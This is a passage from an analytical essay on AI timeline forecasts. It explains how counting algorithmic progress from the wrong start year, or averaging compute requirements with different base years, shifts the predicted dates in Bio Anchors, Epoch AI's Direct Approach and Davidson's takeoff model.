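The ceiling can be set too high even if the forecaster starts counting progress in the right year. This makes no difference to the worked example, because the requirement of 1e32 FLOP is met before algorithms reach the correct ceiling in 2030.5. With a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, it would move the date from about 2036.5 to about 2033.9. Under the correct ceiling, algorithms stop improving in 2030.5 and physical compute has to close the rest of the gap. Under the higher ceiling, algorithms keep improving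 until 2033.5.

Once algorithms have reached their ceiling, only compute is still growing, so the shift becomes a(b − s)/c. For the same 1.43 OOMs, the shift is now 2.6 years, compared with 1.4 years in the original example.

If the ceiling is right but the start year is too early, the error eventually disappears. A forecaster who counts from 2020 has algorithms reach the ceiling of 3.57 OOMs in 2027.5 instead of 2030.5. From 2030.5 on, this forecast matches the correct one, so the date for a requirement of 1e36 is still 2036.5. If the ceiling is wrong too, the date is 2033.9, and correcting only the start year doesn't change it.

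Epoch AI states its ceiling relative to 2023, with a median of about 5.2 OOMs. In its model, algorithmic gains level off gradually according to the formula

gain = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

L is the largest possible gain, and v is what the gain would be without that limit. When v is much smaller than L, the limit has almost no effect. When v equals L, the gain is 63% of the maximum, or 0.2 OOMs below it. Because the gain levels off so late, treating the limit as sharp, as in the examples above, is a reasonable approximation.

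In Bio Anchors, the medium-horizon ceiling on algorithmic progress is three OOMs beyond 2020. Someone combining it with a 2023 requirement has to estimate how much of that progress had already happened by 2023. At Cotra's rate of one halving every two years, it's 0.45 OOMs. At threefold improvement a year, it's 1.43, or nearly half the total. A forecaster might reasonably conclude from such fast progress that the original ceiling was too low, but a higher ceiling would be a new estimate and would need its own base year.

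### Growth rates that are too high

A forecast can also come out too early because it assumes too high a rate of algorithmic progress, and the result may look much like the effect of a wrong start year. However, a wrong start year adds the same error in every year, while the error from a wrong rate is zero in the base year and grows from then on. If algorithms actually improve twofold a year and a forecaster assumes threefold, the error is 0.18 OOMs after one year, 1.2 OOMs after 6.8 years and 2.6 OOMs after 15 years. For distant dates, a wrong rate can therefore matter far more than a wrong start year.

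This happened with Davidson's forecast, though the rate was too low instead of too high. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's more recent growth figures into the model, and its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Algorithmic progress accounted for most of the difference between the two growth rates. This error is separate from double counting, because a forecaster can use the right start year and still be wrong about how fast algorithms improve.

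An error in the start year can also cancel out an error in the growth rate. In the worked example, a forecaster who counts from 2020 but assumes algorithms improve only 2.1-fold a year would get the correct date of 2029.8. A plausible date is therefore no evidence that the start year is right. Correcting the growth rate to threefold would then make the date less accurate, because nothing would offset the wrong start year.

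### Progress after the base year

Most of the algorithmic progress in the worked example is legitimate to count, because 3.24 orders of magnitude of it occur between 2023 and 2029.8, after the base year.

Progress should be counted from the base year, the year whose algorithms the compute requirement assumes, even if that is several years before the forecast is written. A forecaster writing in 2026 should therefore count the improvements of 2024 and 2025 if the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms. If the forecaster first lowers the requirement to account for those improvements, the base year becomes 2026, and the forecaster must then count only progress made from that point on.

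A forecaster worried about double counting could easily overcorrect by leaving out algorithmic progress altogether. In the worked example, compute alone would then have to close the full gap of seven OOMs, which would move the date to about 2035.7. That is nearly six years too late, a larger error than the 1.4 years too early that came from counting from 2020.

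## Published models examined for the error

To check a published forecast for double counting, a reader has to find its base year and its start year. Forecasters usually state the base year in a phrase such as "with 2022 algorithms", but the start year may appear only in an equation or in the label of an input field. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, Davidson's takeoff model and a 2025 update of Davidson's model give enough detail to compare the two dates. None of them clearly counts the same progress twice, but two of them have labels that disagree, and a forecaster who moves a number from one model to another can easily be off by two years in either direction.

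### Two labels for the Direct Approach requirement

The Direct Approach requirement assumes 2022 algorithms in Epoch AI's article, which Matthew Barnett wrote, and 2023 algorithms in a footnote to the interactive model. Which label is right matters because of the start year, which appears in the model's appendix. Leaving aside the ceiling, the algorithmic multiplier in year t is

A_t = 10^(a(t − 2022))

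where a is the rate of progress in OOMs a year. The multiplier equals one in 2022, so the start year is 2022. If the requirement assumes 2022 algorithms, the two years match. If it assumes 2023 algorithms, the model counts the progress from 2022 to 2023 twice.

The appendix also gives the parameters for calculating how much progress that is. Epoch AI runs the model many times, each time drawing a new value of a by multiplying two random numbers. The first is yearly progress in computer vision, which averages 0.55 OOMs. The second allows for faster or slower progress in potentially transformative models, with a median of about 0.66. The product has a median of about 0.37 OOMs a year, or a factor of 2.3.

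Suppose the requirement is 1e32 FLOP. The model starts in 2023 with about $60 million for the largest training run and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, enough for 2.4e25 FLOP. In the appendix, spending grows by about 63% a year and more specialised chips add about 0.1 OOMs a year. If the price of compute also halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumes, physical compute grows by 0.43 OOMs a year and effective compute by 0.80.

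For 2023, the model multiplies the 2.4e25 FLOP by 2.3 to get 5.6e25 effective FLOP, which leaves a gap of 6.3 OOMs and gives a date of about 2030.8. This is correct if the requirement is defined for 2022 algorithms. If it is defined for 2023 algorithms, the multiplier should still be one in 2023. The gap would then be 6.6 OOMs and the date about 2031.3, so the model's date would be five and a half months too early.

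Even that may be too large. The appendix's estimate for computer vision has an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 OOMs a year, the same range as a staff poll that Epoch AI says it replaced in July 2023. The main text gives 0.4 OOMs a year, not 0.55. At 0.4, with the same adjustment for transformative models, the extra year amounts to 0.27 OOMs, and the error is less than five months.

The 2022 label fits the derivation better, because the training runs behind the Chinchilla law can't have used methods from 2023. If that label is right, Epoch AI worded the footnote loosely and the model's dates cause no double counting.

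One part of the model does use information from 2023. To lower the probability of small compute requirements, Epoch AI represents developers' past attempts as a sequence of runs at 1e17, 1e23 and 1e25 FLOP, all in physical compute. A run of 1e25 FLOP with 2023 algorithms is equivalent to about 2.3e25 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, so if the base year is 2022, the adjustment should extend to slightly larger requirements. This would affect only requirements close to 1e25 FLOP, which are far below the centre of the distribution.

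The ceiling on algorithmic progress is relative to 2023, but the formula applies it to gains since 2022. If gains should be counted from 2022, the median ceiling should be about 5.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of 5.2, and the model's latest dates are a little too late. If they should be counted from 2023, the ceiling is right but the start year is wrong. The choice hardly affects the median date of 2029, because by then algorithms have gained only about 2.6 OOMs, half of what the ceiling allows.

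The printed equations may also differ from the program. The equation for chip specialisation takes the larger of two numbers, but the text describes a cap of 250-fold, which would require taking the smaller. The spending variable has a 2022 subscript, although it stands for the amount available in 2023. This causes no problem because the investment equation uses the previous year's value, so the money is available in 2023 as intended. The equation for algorithms has no such lag. If the program includes that lag, the algorithmic multiplier is 1 in 2023, which agrees with both the footnote and the ceiling. The model would then have no double counting under the 2023 label, but would omit a year of progress under the 2022 label. Epoch AI has released the code, so a reader could check.

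Users who enter their own compute requirement can introduce the error themselves. Barnett's central estimate in Epoch AI's article is about 1e32 FLOP "using 2023 algorithms". The 1e35 in the same article is higher mainly because it is a soft upper bound; a year of algorithmic progress accounts for only 0.37 of the three orders of magnitude between them. Someone who enters 1e32 in a model that counts algorithmic progress from 2022 counts one year of progress twice, and could correct this by entering 2.3e32. Barnett's estimate has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, roughly eight times the size of the correction.

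### Swapping requirements between models

Barnett's article suggests a swap that would cause a larger mismatch. The interactive model normally uses the Direct Approach for its compute requirement, but according to Epoch AI, the Bio Anchors distribution "can easily be used in its place". The model can run with either because both are probability distributions over training compute. However, the Bio Anchors requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, while the model counts algorithmic progress only from 2022. Without another adjustment, the model omits the progress between 2020 and 2022. This is the opposite of double counting, and it makes the predicted dates too late.

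The reverse swap makes forecasts too early. If a forecaster uses a compute requirement from the Direct Approach in Bio Anchors without moving the start year from 2020 to 2022, the model counts two years of algorithmic progress twice.

The table shows the size of both errors at three rates of algorithmic progress, assuming physical compute grows steadily by 0.43 OOMs a year in Epoch AI's model and 0.27 in Bio Anchors.

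| Rate of algorithmic progress | Progress from 2020 to 2022 (OOMs) | Bio Anchors requirement in Epoch AI's model | Direct Approach requirement in Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every two years | 0.30 | 0.5 years too late | 0.7 years too early |
| 0.37 OOMs a year | 0.73 | 0.9 years too late | 1.1 years too early |
| Threefold a year | 0.95 | 1.0 years too late | 1.3 years too early |

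The errors are larger in Bio Anchors because its physical compute grows more slowly. The errors in both models would be even larger for high requirements, which developers could meet only after growth had slowed.

A forecaster can fix the first swap by changing 2022 to 2020 in the formula for A_t. The ceiling then has to rise by 1.1 OOMs, for the three years from 2020 to 2023 at 0.37 OOMs a year.

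The correction for the reverse swap belongs in the line of Cotra's spreadsheet that accounts for progress before 2025. If the compute needed halves every two years, it falls by 0.75 OOMs from 2020 to 2025, but by only 0.45 OOMs from 2022 to 2025. Someone who replaces the 2020-algorithm requirement with a 2022-algorithm one but leaves the 0.75 in place therefore double counts the 0.30 OOMs of progress from 2020 to 2022.

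Substituting Cotra's distribution into Epoch AI's model can cause a second error, which could easily matter more than using the wrong base year. Cotra's distribution is not an upper bound like the Direct Approach's, so it shouldn't go through the step in which Epoch AI moves requirements two sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP on a log scale. That step would lower a requirement of 1e35 FLOP by nearly three OOMs, to about 1.4e32, whereas leaving out two years of progress is equivalent to raising the requirement by less than one.

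### Davidson's 1e36 FLOP

The label for the unit in Davidson's takeoff model is also a problem, although the full study defines the unit carefully. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures training runs in "2020-FLOP", or effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.

Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 1e36 2020-FLOP. Davidson starts from Bio Anchors, taking 1e35 as the median for transformative AI, and adds one order of magnitude because AGI is probably harder to build. This adjustment doesn't change the base year, so the result still assumes 2020 algorithms.

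Epoch AI built the online version of the model, which labels the compute requirement differently. The page headed *Monte Carlo analysis* gives the median requirement as about 1e36 FLOP "using 2022 algorithms". Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the website, refers to the "2022 FLOP" required to automate all productive tasks. In the website's playground, where users can change the inputs, the field for the requirement also specifies 2022 algorithms, and the simulation begins in 2022.

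The published results suggest that Davidson changed only the label on the requirement, rather than estimating it again for 2022 and arriving at the same round number. A Monte Carlo analysis runs a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from the author's ranges. Davidson's summary of the study gives a median of 2.9 years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with 0.3 years at the 1st percentile and 28 at the 99th. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page has the same figures, and both give 2043 as the median date for AGI. The two labels therefore seem to describe the same set of simulations.

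If the 2020 label is right, the online model leaves out two years of algorithmic progress. At Davidson's rate, two years amount to 0.24 OOMs, so the requirement with 2022 algorithms should be about 5.7e35 FLOP instead of 1e36. Effective compute grows by 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs a year in the simple version of the model, so the omission would make the date four to seven months too late. If progress were threefold a year, the omission would be 0.95 OOMs and the requirement with 2022 algorithms would be close to 1e35 FLOP.

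The 2022 label is also defensible, because Davidson keeps Cotra's allowance for two to five years of further development work. The requirement therefore already includes some of the progress from 2020 to 2022, and starting the count in 2022 may be no less accurate than starting it in 2020. The order of magnitude added for the difficulty of AGI is itself a rough guess, and it is about four times the disputed 0.24 orders of magnitude.

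The label also has little effect on the study's main question of how long the transition takes once AI has become economically important. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example in which some weaker AI requires 1e30 2020-FLOP and AGI requires 1e36. Effective compute grows by about 0.48 OOMs a year, so the six OOMs between them take about 13 years. If both numbers referred to 2022 algorithms instead, they would still be six OOMs apart, so each milestone's date would move but the time between them would stay the same if the growth rate did not change.

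In another passage, Davidson compares two amounts of compute with different base years. The largest training run as of July 2022, for Google's PaLM, used about 3e24 FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares this with the requirement of 1e36 2020-FLOP to get a limit on how much further AI has to go. But PaLM used 2022 algorithms, so at Davidson's rate of algorithmic progress its 3e24 FLOP were worth about 5e24 2020-FLOP. This makes the distance 11.3 OOMs instead of 11.5. Davidson rounds the limit up to 12, so the difference doesn't matter.

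### Numbers from elsewhere in Davidson's model

Double counting becomes possible when someone enters a requirement with a later base year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did something close to this when Barnett first published the Direct Approach. Barnett's central range was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Kokotajlo entered both ends into the online version of Davidson's model, with some variation in the other settings, and got dates from 2029 to 2044. When he also doubled the returns to software research, which determine how much algorithms improve each time cumulative research spending doubles, the dates ran from 2027 to 2033.

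Kokotajlo's inputs are correct by the online labels, since Barnett's range and the input field both refer to 2022 algorithms, but they are incorrect by the definitions in Davidson's study. If the field expects 2020-FLOP, Kokotajlo should have entered about 1.7e30 and 1.7e35. In the first pair of dates, five OOMs of compute correspond to 15 years, or three years per OOM, so an error of 0.24 OOMs would make the dates about nine months too early on average. The effect would probably be smaller at the near end of the range, where growth is faster.

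Kokotajlo has also suggested entering 3e29 FLOP, a personal median from some years earlier that came from the Bio Anchors framework. That number presumably assumes 2020 algorithms, so entering it unchanged under the online label leaves out two years of progress and makes the date slightly late. The same input field can therefore produce either error, depending on where the user's number comes from.

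Readers can also make this mistake when they simply compare two requirements. In the comments on Epoch AI's article, one reader set Barnett's 1e32 FLOP beside a more aggressive version of Davidson's model, which has a median requirement of 1e31 and a median date of about 2033.7 for full automation. The reader described the difference in requirements as one OOM. But Barnett's figure assumes 2023 algorithms. If the 1e31 assumes 2022 algorithms and progress is 0.37 OOMs a year, it is equivalent to about 4e30 with 2023 algorithms, and the difference is 1.4 OOMs. If it assumes 2020 algorithms, the difference is 2.1 OOMs. The two forecasters disagreed about the difficulty of the problem by more than the raw numbers suggest. (The reader did note another reason for caution, which is that Barnett's figure is for transformative AI and the other is for AGI.)

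The same issue may arise in newer interactive models. *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and the wider economy together, and lets users explore different assumptions about both. Anyone who uses a compute requirement from an older forecast in such a model would first have to match the reference years of the two.

### A requirement worked out from current systems

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model avoids double counting even though it draws on AI systems from 2024. Crox raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about twelvefold a year and replaced the 1e36 FLOP requirement with a much lower one based on how much work AI could already do.

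The calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives about 3e25 FLOP. Crox then applies threefold algorithmic progress a year and gets about 5e26 effective FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. This is an increase of about 17-fold, or two and a half years of progress. (Crox calls both figures effective FLOP, but the formula gives physical FLOP, so only the second is really in 2022 terms.)

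Crox makes rougher estimates for two other systems, using price as a guide to size. These are about 5e26 effective FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 1e27 for OpenAI's o1. Crox takes the higher figure as the level of the best systems in late 2024.

The next step is to estimate how far those systems were from full automation. Davidson's central assumption is that effective compute has to grow by two orders of magnitude (OOMs) to get from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate 20%, and by another four to reach 100%. Crox judges that systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. If each doubling of the share takes the same proportional increase in compute at these low levels, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOMs beyond 1%, which leaves 5.4 of the six OOMs needed for full automation. Increasing 1e27 FLOP by 5.4 OOMs gives about 2.5e32 FLOP, close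 to Crox's requirement of 2e32.

Crox enters 2e32 in the field that specifies 2022 algorithms. The evidence about what AI could do comes from 2024, but the number is in 2022 terms, which matches the year from which the model counts progress. With Davidson's best-guess settings, the model had predicted full automation around 2040. The new requirement alone moves this to 2032, the new growth rates alone move it to late 2034, and both together move it to late 2028. Crox's final estimate is around 2030, after allowing for slower growth as training runs become more expensive.

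If Crox had skipped the conversion and used physical compute throughout, the requirement would have been about 17 times lower, or 1.2e31 FLOP. That requirement would be valid with late-2024 algorithms but too low in a model that counts progress from 2022, because the model would count again the two and a half years of progress that had already helped the 2024 systems reach their level of ability. This would add about 1.2 OOMs of false progress. At twelvefold growth a year, or 1.08 OOMs, the date would be about 1.1 years too early.

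Another advantage of the conversion is that the date doesn't depend on how fast algorithms really improved between 2022 and 2024. If that improvement is g OOMs, Crox's method raises the requirement by g, because it multiplies the compute of current systems by past progress. The model's effective compute for any year after 2024 also includes g. The two cancel, so only progress after 2024 affects when effective compute reaches the requirement. If algorithms had improved only twofold a year from 2022 to 2024, Crox's requirement and the model's effective compute would both be too high by the same amount.

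This works only if the forecaster uses the same rate for past years when calculating the requirement and when adjusting it for later progress. Crox's conservative scenario, for example, has algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. A forecaster who applied that lower rate from 2022 on, but kept a requirement calculated with the higher rate, would end up with a requirement about 0.8 OOMs too high and predict too late a date. Applying the lower rate only to future years would avoid this error.

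The 2.5% is probably the weakest number in the calculation. Crox considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible for AI systems of the time. With Davidson's six-OOM gap left unchanged, varying the number across that range moves the requirement by about 1.5 OOMs, somewhat more than the 1.2 OOMs that double counting would have removed.

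## Averaging estimates that assume different years

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust either Bio Anchors or the Direct Approach may want to combine the compute requirements from both. If the two requirements assume algorithms from different years, the combined number doesn't correspond to either year, so the forecaster has no base year from which to count algorithmic progress. The predicted date can then be too early or too late, depending on the forecasting model's start year.

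### A worked average

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the median requirement in Bio Anchors, about 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and Barnett's central estimate in Epoch AI's article, 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. It makes sense to average the logarithms of numbers this far apart. An ordinary average would be about 5e34 FLOP, and Barnett's figure would hardly affect it. The average of the logarithms, 35 and 32, is 33.5, or about 3e33 FLOP.

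The forecaster has to convert one estimate to the other's year before averaging them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they gained a factor of 27, or 1.43 OOMs, from 2020 to 2023. Barnett's 1e32 is then equivalent to 2.7e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the average of the logarithms is 34.2. Converting in the other direction turns 1e35 into 3.7e33 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and the average is 32.8. These two averages express the same requirement in terms of different years' algorithms. Averaging the estimates without converting either gives 33.5, which is about 0.72 OOMs from each of them.

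Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the largest training run of 2023 is 1e25 FLOP and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The converted average gives a date of 2030.6. Putting 33.5 into a model that counts progress from 2020 gives 2029.9, which is 0.7 years too early. Putting it into a model that counts from 2023 gives 2031.3, which is 0.7 years too late.

Careless averaging therefore makes timelines too short only if the forecaster keeps the 2020 start. This could easily happen to someone who adds newer estimates to a working copy of Bio Anchors as they appear. Someone who adds Cotra's requirement to a model that starts in 2023 would instead get timelines that are too long.

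For an average of logarithms, the size of the error follows from the weights. If estimate i has weight w_i and base year b_i, the unconverted average is the correct requirement for the algorithms of the year

b̄ = Σ w_i b_i

In the example, the average year b̄ is the middle of 2021. The earlier formula still holds with b̄ in place of b, so the date is too early by a(b̄ − s)/(a + c) years. With 80% of the weight on Barnett's estimate, b̄ is 2022.4. Counting algorithmic progress from 2020 then makes the date 1.1 years too early, and counting it from 2023 makes the date 0.3 years too late.

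A forecaster could mistake this shift for new evidence. Suppose the second source had only restated the first, giving 3.7e33 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The forecaster would have learned nothing, so the date should stay at 2031.3. But averaging the two estimates without converting them gives 34.3, and a model that counts algorithmic progress from 2020 would then put the date at 2030.6.

### How far apart the estimates really are

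The two original figures differ by 3 OOMs. When both are converted to either year, they differ by about 1.6 OOMs, so nearly half of the apparent disagreement came from three years of algorithmic progress. The figures give dates of 2031.3 and 2029.8 when each is used correctly on its own, a difference of a year and a half.

Conversion narrows this gap because the newer figure is lower, and would widen it if the newer figure were higher. Estimates with the same FLOP figure can also differ once converted to the same year. For example, 1e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 1e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms are 1.4 OOMs apart.

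The 1.6 OOM gap is uncertain because the rate of progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is close to threefold progress a year. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months. With a halving time of 22 months, three years of progress would be 0.5 OOMs, and the estimates would remain 2.5 OOMs apart. With a halving time of 2 months, it would be 5.4 OOMs, and Barnett's requirement would be the higher of the two, but this implies a 64-fold improvement every year, which is hard to believe. In the comments on Epoch AI's article, Barnett treats one FLOP in 2023 as worth about two in 2022, which would leave a gap of 2.1 OOMs.

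The older label is also imprecise, because Cotra's "2020 algorithms" allow for some further development work. If that allowance is worth two years of ordinary progress, the 1e35 is a 2022 requirement, and the forecaster should adjust it by only 0.48 OOMs. Still, leaving the figures unconverted means assuming that algorithms did not improve at all in three years, which is well outside Ho and colleagues' interval.

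Even after conversion, the two figures measure slightly different things. Barnett dates transformative AI to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive. Barnett's requirement is the size of the largest training run in the year before, assuming nobody acts to delay the technology. If the economy takes longer than a year to respond to a sufficiently capable model, training runs keep growing in the meantime, and the requirement includes that growth. At 10.7-fold growth, each extra year adds about one OOM. Cotra's requirement is the compute that would be enough to train the model, so it doesn't include this lag. A forecaster who expects one extra year of lag should lower Barnett's figure to about 1e31 before averaging, which would widen the gap again to 2.6 OOMs.

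Barnett makes a similar adjustment in the comments when comparing the article with Davidson's model, which forecasts full automation. Because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI, Barnett sets the model's requirement to 1e33 FLOP instead of 1e32, and gets a median of about 2032 for when world output grows 30% a year. Barnett also points out that the model uses 2022 FLOP and the article uses 2023 FLOP. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, converting the 1e33 from 2023 to 2022 FLOP would have made it 2e33.

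### Mixing whole distributions

Forecasters usually express a requirement as a probability distribution, and they can combine two distributions by mixing them. In an equal mixture, the probability that the requirement is below any given amount is the average of the probabilities from the two distributions. Mixing keeps more information than averaging two central values, but a wrong base year then distorts the result in a more complicated way.

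This example gives each estimate a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the spread Barnett reports. The table shows the results for the start of each year, using the same growth rates as before.

| Treatment of the two distributions | Median date | Chance of reaching the requirement by 2028 | Chance of not having reached it by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to one year, then mixed | 2030.6 | 20% | 7% |
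| Unconverted, progress counted from 2020 | 2029.9 | 29% | 6% |
| Unconverted, progress counted from 2023 | 2031.3 | 16% | 13% |
| Unconverted, progress counted from mid-2021 | 2030.6 | 22% | 9% |

If the forecaster counts algorithmic progress from 2020, the older half of the mixture is correct, but the newer half gives dates 1.4 years too early. The newer estimate is lower and supplies most of the early probability, so the chance of a date by 2028 rises by nearly half while the chance of a late date barely changes. If the forecaster counts from 2023, the newer half is correct, but the older half gives dates 1.4 years too late, and the chance of a date after 2035 nearly doubles.

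The last row shows why a mixed distribution has no base year. Counting from the middle of 2021 gives exactly the right answer for a simple average. For the mixture, it gives the right median but makes both tails too large, because the two halves are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. No start year corrects both halves. For the same reason, the mixture's standard deviation is 3.4 OOMs before conversion and 3.1 after.

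The actual Bio Anchors distribution is much wider than this bell curve, covering more than 20 OOMs according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. In a mixture with Barnett's distribution, nearly all of the probability on very high compute requirements would therefore come from Bio Anchors. Counting algorithmic progress from 2023 would make the latest forecast dates even later.

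The low end of the distributions needs separate treatment because both forecasts remove probability from amounts of compute that developers have already tried. Cotra rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, by less towards the top of that range. Together, these adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. By 2023 developers had trained models with about 1e25 FLOP, which is equivalent to 2.7e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if progress is threefold a year. Training runs had therefore covered most of the range that Cotra only partly ruled out, without producing transformative AI. A forecaster who pools the two distributions should convert Cotra's first and then update it on the later training runs. Otherwise the mixture will include some very early dates that those runs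 have already ruled out.

### How Bio Anchors pools requirements

Bio Anchors pools compute requirements directly with a single base year, because all six of Cotra's hypotheses assume 2020 algorithms. Each hypothesis's weight is the probability that it correctly describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough. The weights can add up to one because the hypotheses are competing estimates of that amount, not separate routes that might each succeed.

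Cotra sets the weights by estimating cumulative probabilities. Given 2020 algorithms, Cotra puts the chance that the evolution anchor or something needing less compute would work at about 90%, and the chance for the long-horizon hypothesis or something needing less compute at about 80%, so the evolution anchor gets the 10% difference. The three hypotheses needing the least compute get 35% of the 80% between them. Cotra splits the remaining 45% into 30% for the medium-horizon hypothesis and 15% for the long-horizon one, because Cotra considers the medium-horizon hypothesis more likely.

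These weights have a base year too. Cotra gives the genome anchor only 10%, partly because researchers seemed unlikely to quickly discover an architecture that works like a genome. If a forecaster revised that judgement because of research published in 2023, but left the anchors at their 2020 values and kept counting progress from 2020, the distribution would mix two base years. Changing the weights can have a large effect. Moving ten percentage points from the long-horizon hypothesis to the short-horizon one lowers the average logarithm by 0.7 OOMs, as much as the unconverted average did in the worked example. The revision is legitimate if the new research shows that 2020 algorithms were already better than Cotra thought.

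Under Cotra's assumptions, a forecaster also can't convert the whole mixture with one shift, because the compute requirements of the six hypotheses fall at different rates. From 2020 to 2023, the requirement falls by 0.26 OOMs for the lifetime anchor, 0.30 for the short-horizon and genome hypotheses, and 0.45 for the other three. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are too low, and it has no definite requirement. Cotra draws it on the chart as an arbitrary "dummy distribution" and assumes in the forecast that transformative AI would then not arrive this century. The full mixture therefore has a median but no meaningful average logarithm. To add Barnett's estimate, a forecaster has to convert the six hypotheses separately and keep the last 10% as a chance that the date falls after 2100.

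### Pooling dates instead

A forecaster can avoid converting the compute requirements to a common year by running each model with its own base year and start year and then combining the resulting dates. The dates can be combined directly because they aren't measured relative to any year's algorithms. If all the models use the same projections of compute and algorithmic progress, mixing their date distributions gives the same result as converting the requirements and mixing those, because each requirement has the same chance of being met by a given year either way.

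With single numbers, the two methods can differ a little. In the worked example, 2031.3 and 2029.8 average to 2030.6, the same date that the converted average gives. But if growth slowed to 0.3 OOMs a year from 2030, the higher requirement's date would move to 2034.5. The two dates would then average to 2032.2, while the converted average would give 2031.9.

In practice, the larger difference is that published models make their own assumptions about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's 2020 requirements but replaces the inputs for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency with the median forecasts from a 2022 tournament. This moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The companion piece, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, gives a median of 2036 for the Direct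 Approach with the default inputs of the time. Averaging 2036 with 2090 would combine two sets of assumptions about future spending and prices as well as two compute requirements.

Pooling dates is reasonable for a forecaster who trusts each model as a whole. A forecaster who has better growth figures than the old models, and wants to keep only their estimates of how much compute is needed, should convert those estimates to a common year and apply the better growth figures to all of them.

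### Epoch AI's review of forecasts

Epoch AI pooled dates in a 2023 literature review of forecasts of transformative AI. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Average weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Training compute needed and affordable | 0.50 | 2052 |
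| Semi-informative priors | AI research so far without success | 0.28 | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps to faster economic growth | 0.16 | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | The pace of major discoveries since 1945 | 0.03 | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | When simulating a human brain becomes feasible | 0.03 | 2064 |

The review fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and took the weighted average of the probabilities for each year. It could not pool requirements because only Bio Anchors has a training requirement that better learning algorithms reduce. The weighted average gives a median of 2089, with a 27% chance by 2050 and 54% by 2100. For five forecasts based on people's judgement, the review took the geometric mean of the odds and got a median of 2045.

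According to the review, the results depend on the weights and even more on the method of aggregation. For example, the pooled chance by 2030 is 8%, which equals the highest of the five models' listed figures, while the weighted average of those figures is about 6%. The difference probably comes from the fitted curves. Pooling dates can therefore distort the early tail even when every model has the right start year.

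A commenter on Epoch AI's review questioned whether a weighted average is right when the models describe different paths to transformative AI. If brain emulation has a 25% chance of succeeding by 2050 and machine learning an independent 47% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%, while any weighted average of the two is below 47%. A reply pointed out that some of the other models already cover emulation implicitly. Cotra avoids this problem by defining every hypothesis in terms of the smallest training run that would work, but dates from separate models share no such definition.

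The targets also differ, as the review acknowledges. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, predicted when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must pass for a highly capable human with access to experts. The emulation model predicts when a technology becomes feasible. Barnett's definition, from a later article, requires a visible change in the world. A compute requirement can be adjusted for a harder target, as Davidson did by adding one OOM for AGI, but a date of 2043 doesn't show what to adjust or by how much.

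It is also hard to tell from dates which forecasts share inputs. Another reader, commenting on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, the forum version of the review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches are. Cotra appears twice in the review, once through Bio Anchors and once among the judgement-based forecasts, with a personal median of 2040 that Cotra derived from the same model with updated inputs. Two newer models, Davidson's and GATE, also got their compute requirements by the method of Bio Anchors, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A forecaster who gave equal weight to the dates from Bio Anchors, Davidson's model, GATE and the Direct Approach would give three quarters of the weight to requirements from one method, even though the four dates might be far apart because the models treat automation differently.

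An error in one model's start year can also shift the pooled date. If the Bio Anchors dates in the review had all been a year too early, the pooled median would have been roughly seven months too early, and readers could not have found the cause from the weights or the list of medians. A forecaster who runs each model from its own base year doesn't need to convert between base years, but still has to check that each model uses the right one.

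## When the same improvement is in both the estimate and the growth rate

A forecaster who matches the start year to the base year can still count some algorithmic progress twice through the rate of progress. Forecasters usually base this rate on how fast algorithms improved in the past, including gains from the switch to transformers after 2017 and the discovery in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more text. A requirement based on the Chinchilla law already includes the benefit of both changes. If the forecaster then lowers the requirement each year at a rate that those changes helped to raise, the changes may move the forecast date twice.

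This error is harder to identify than a wrong start year. A forecaster can reasonably use a past rate to predict discoveries that nobody has made yet, and doing so counts nothing twice. But some of the measured progress may not have come from new discoveries.

### How Ho and colleagues measured progress

The threefold yearly rate in the worked examples is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They collected over 400 language models and used about 231 of them, for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the score on a standard collection of text. They then modified the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and data become more effective over time:

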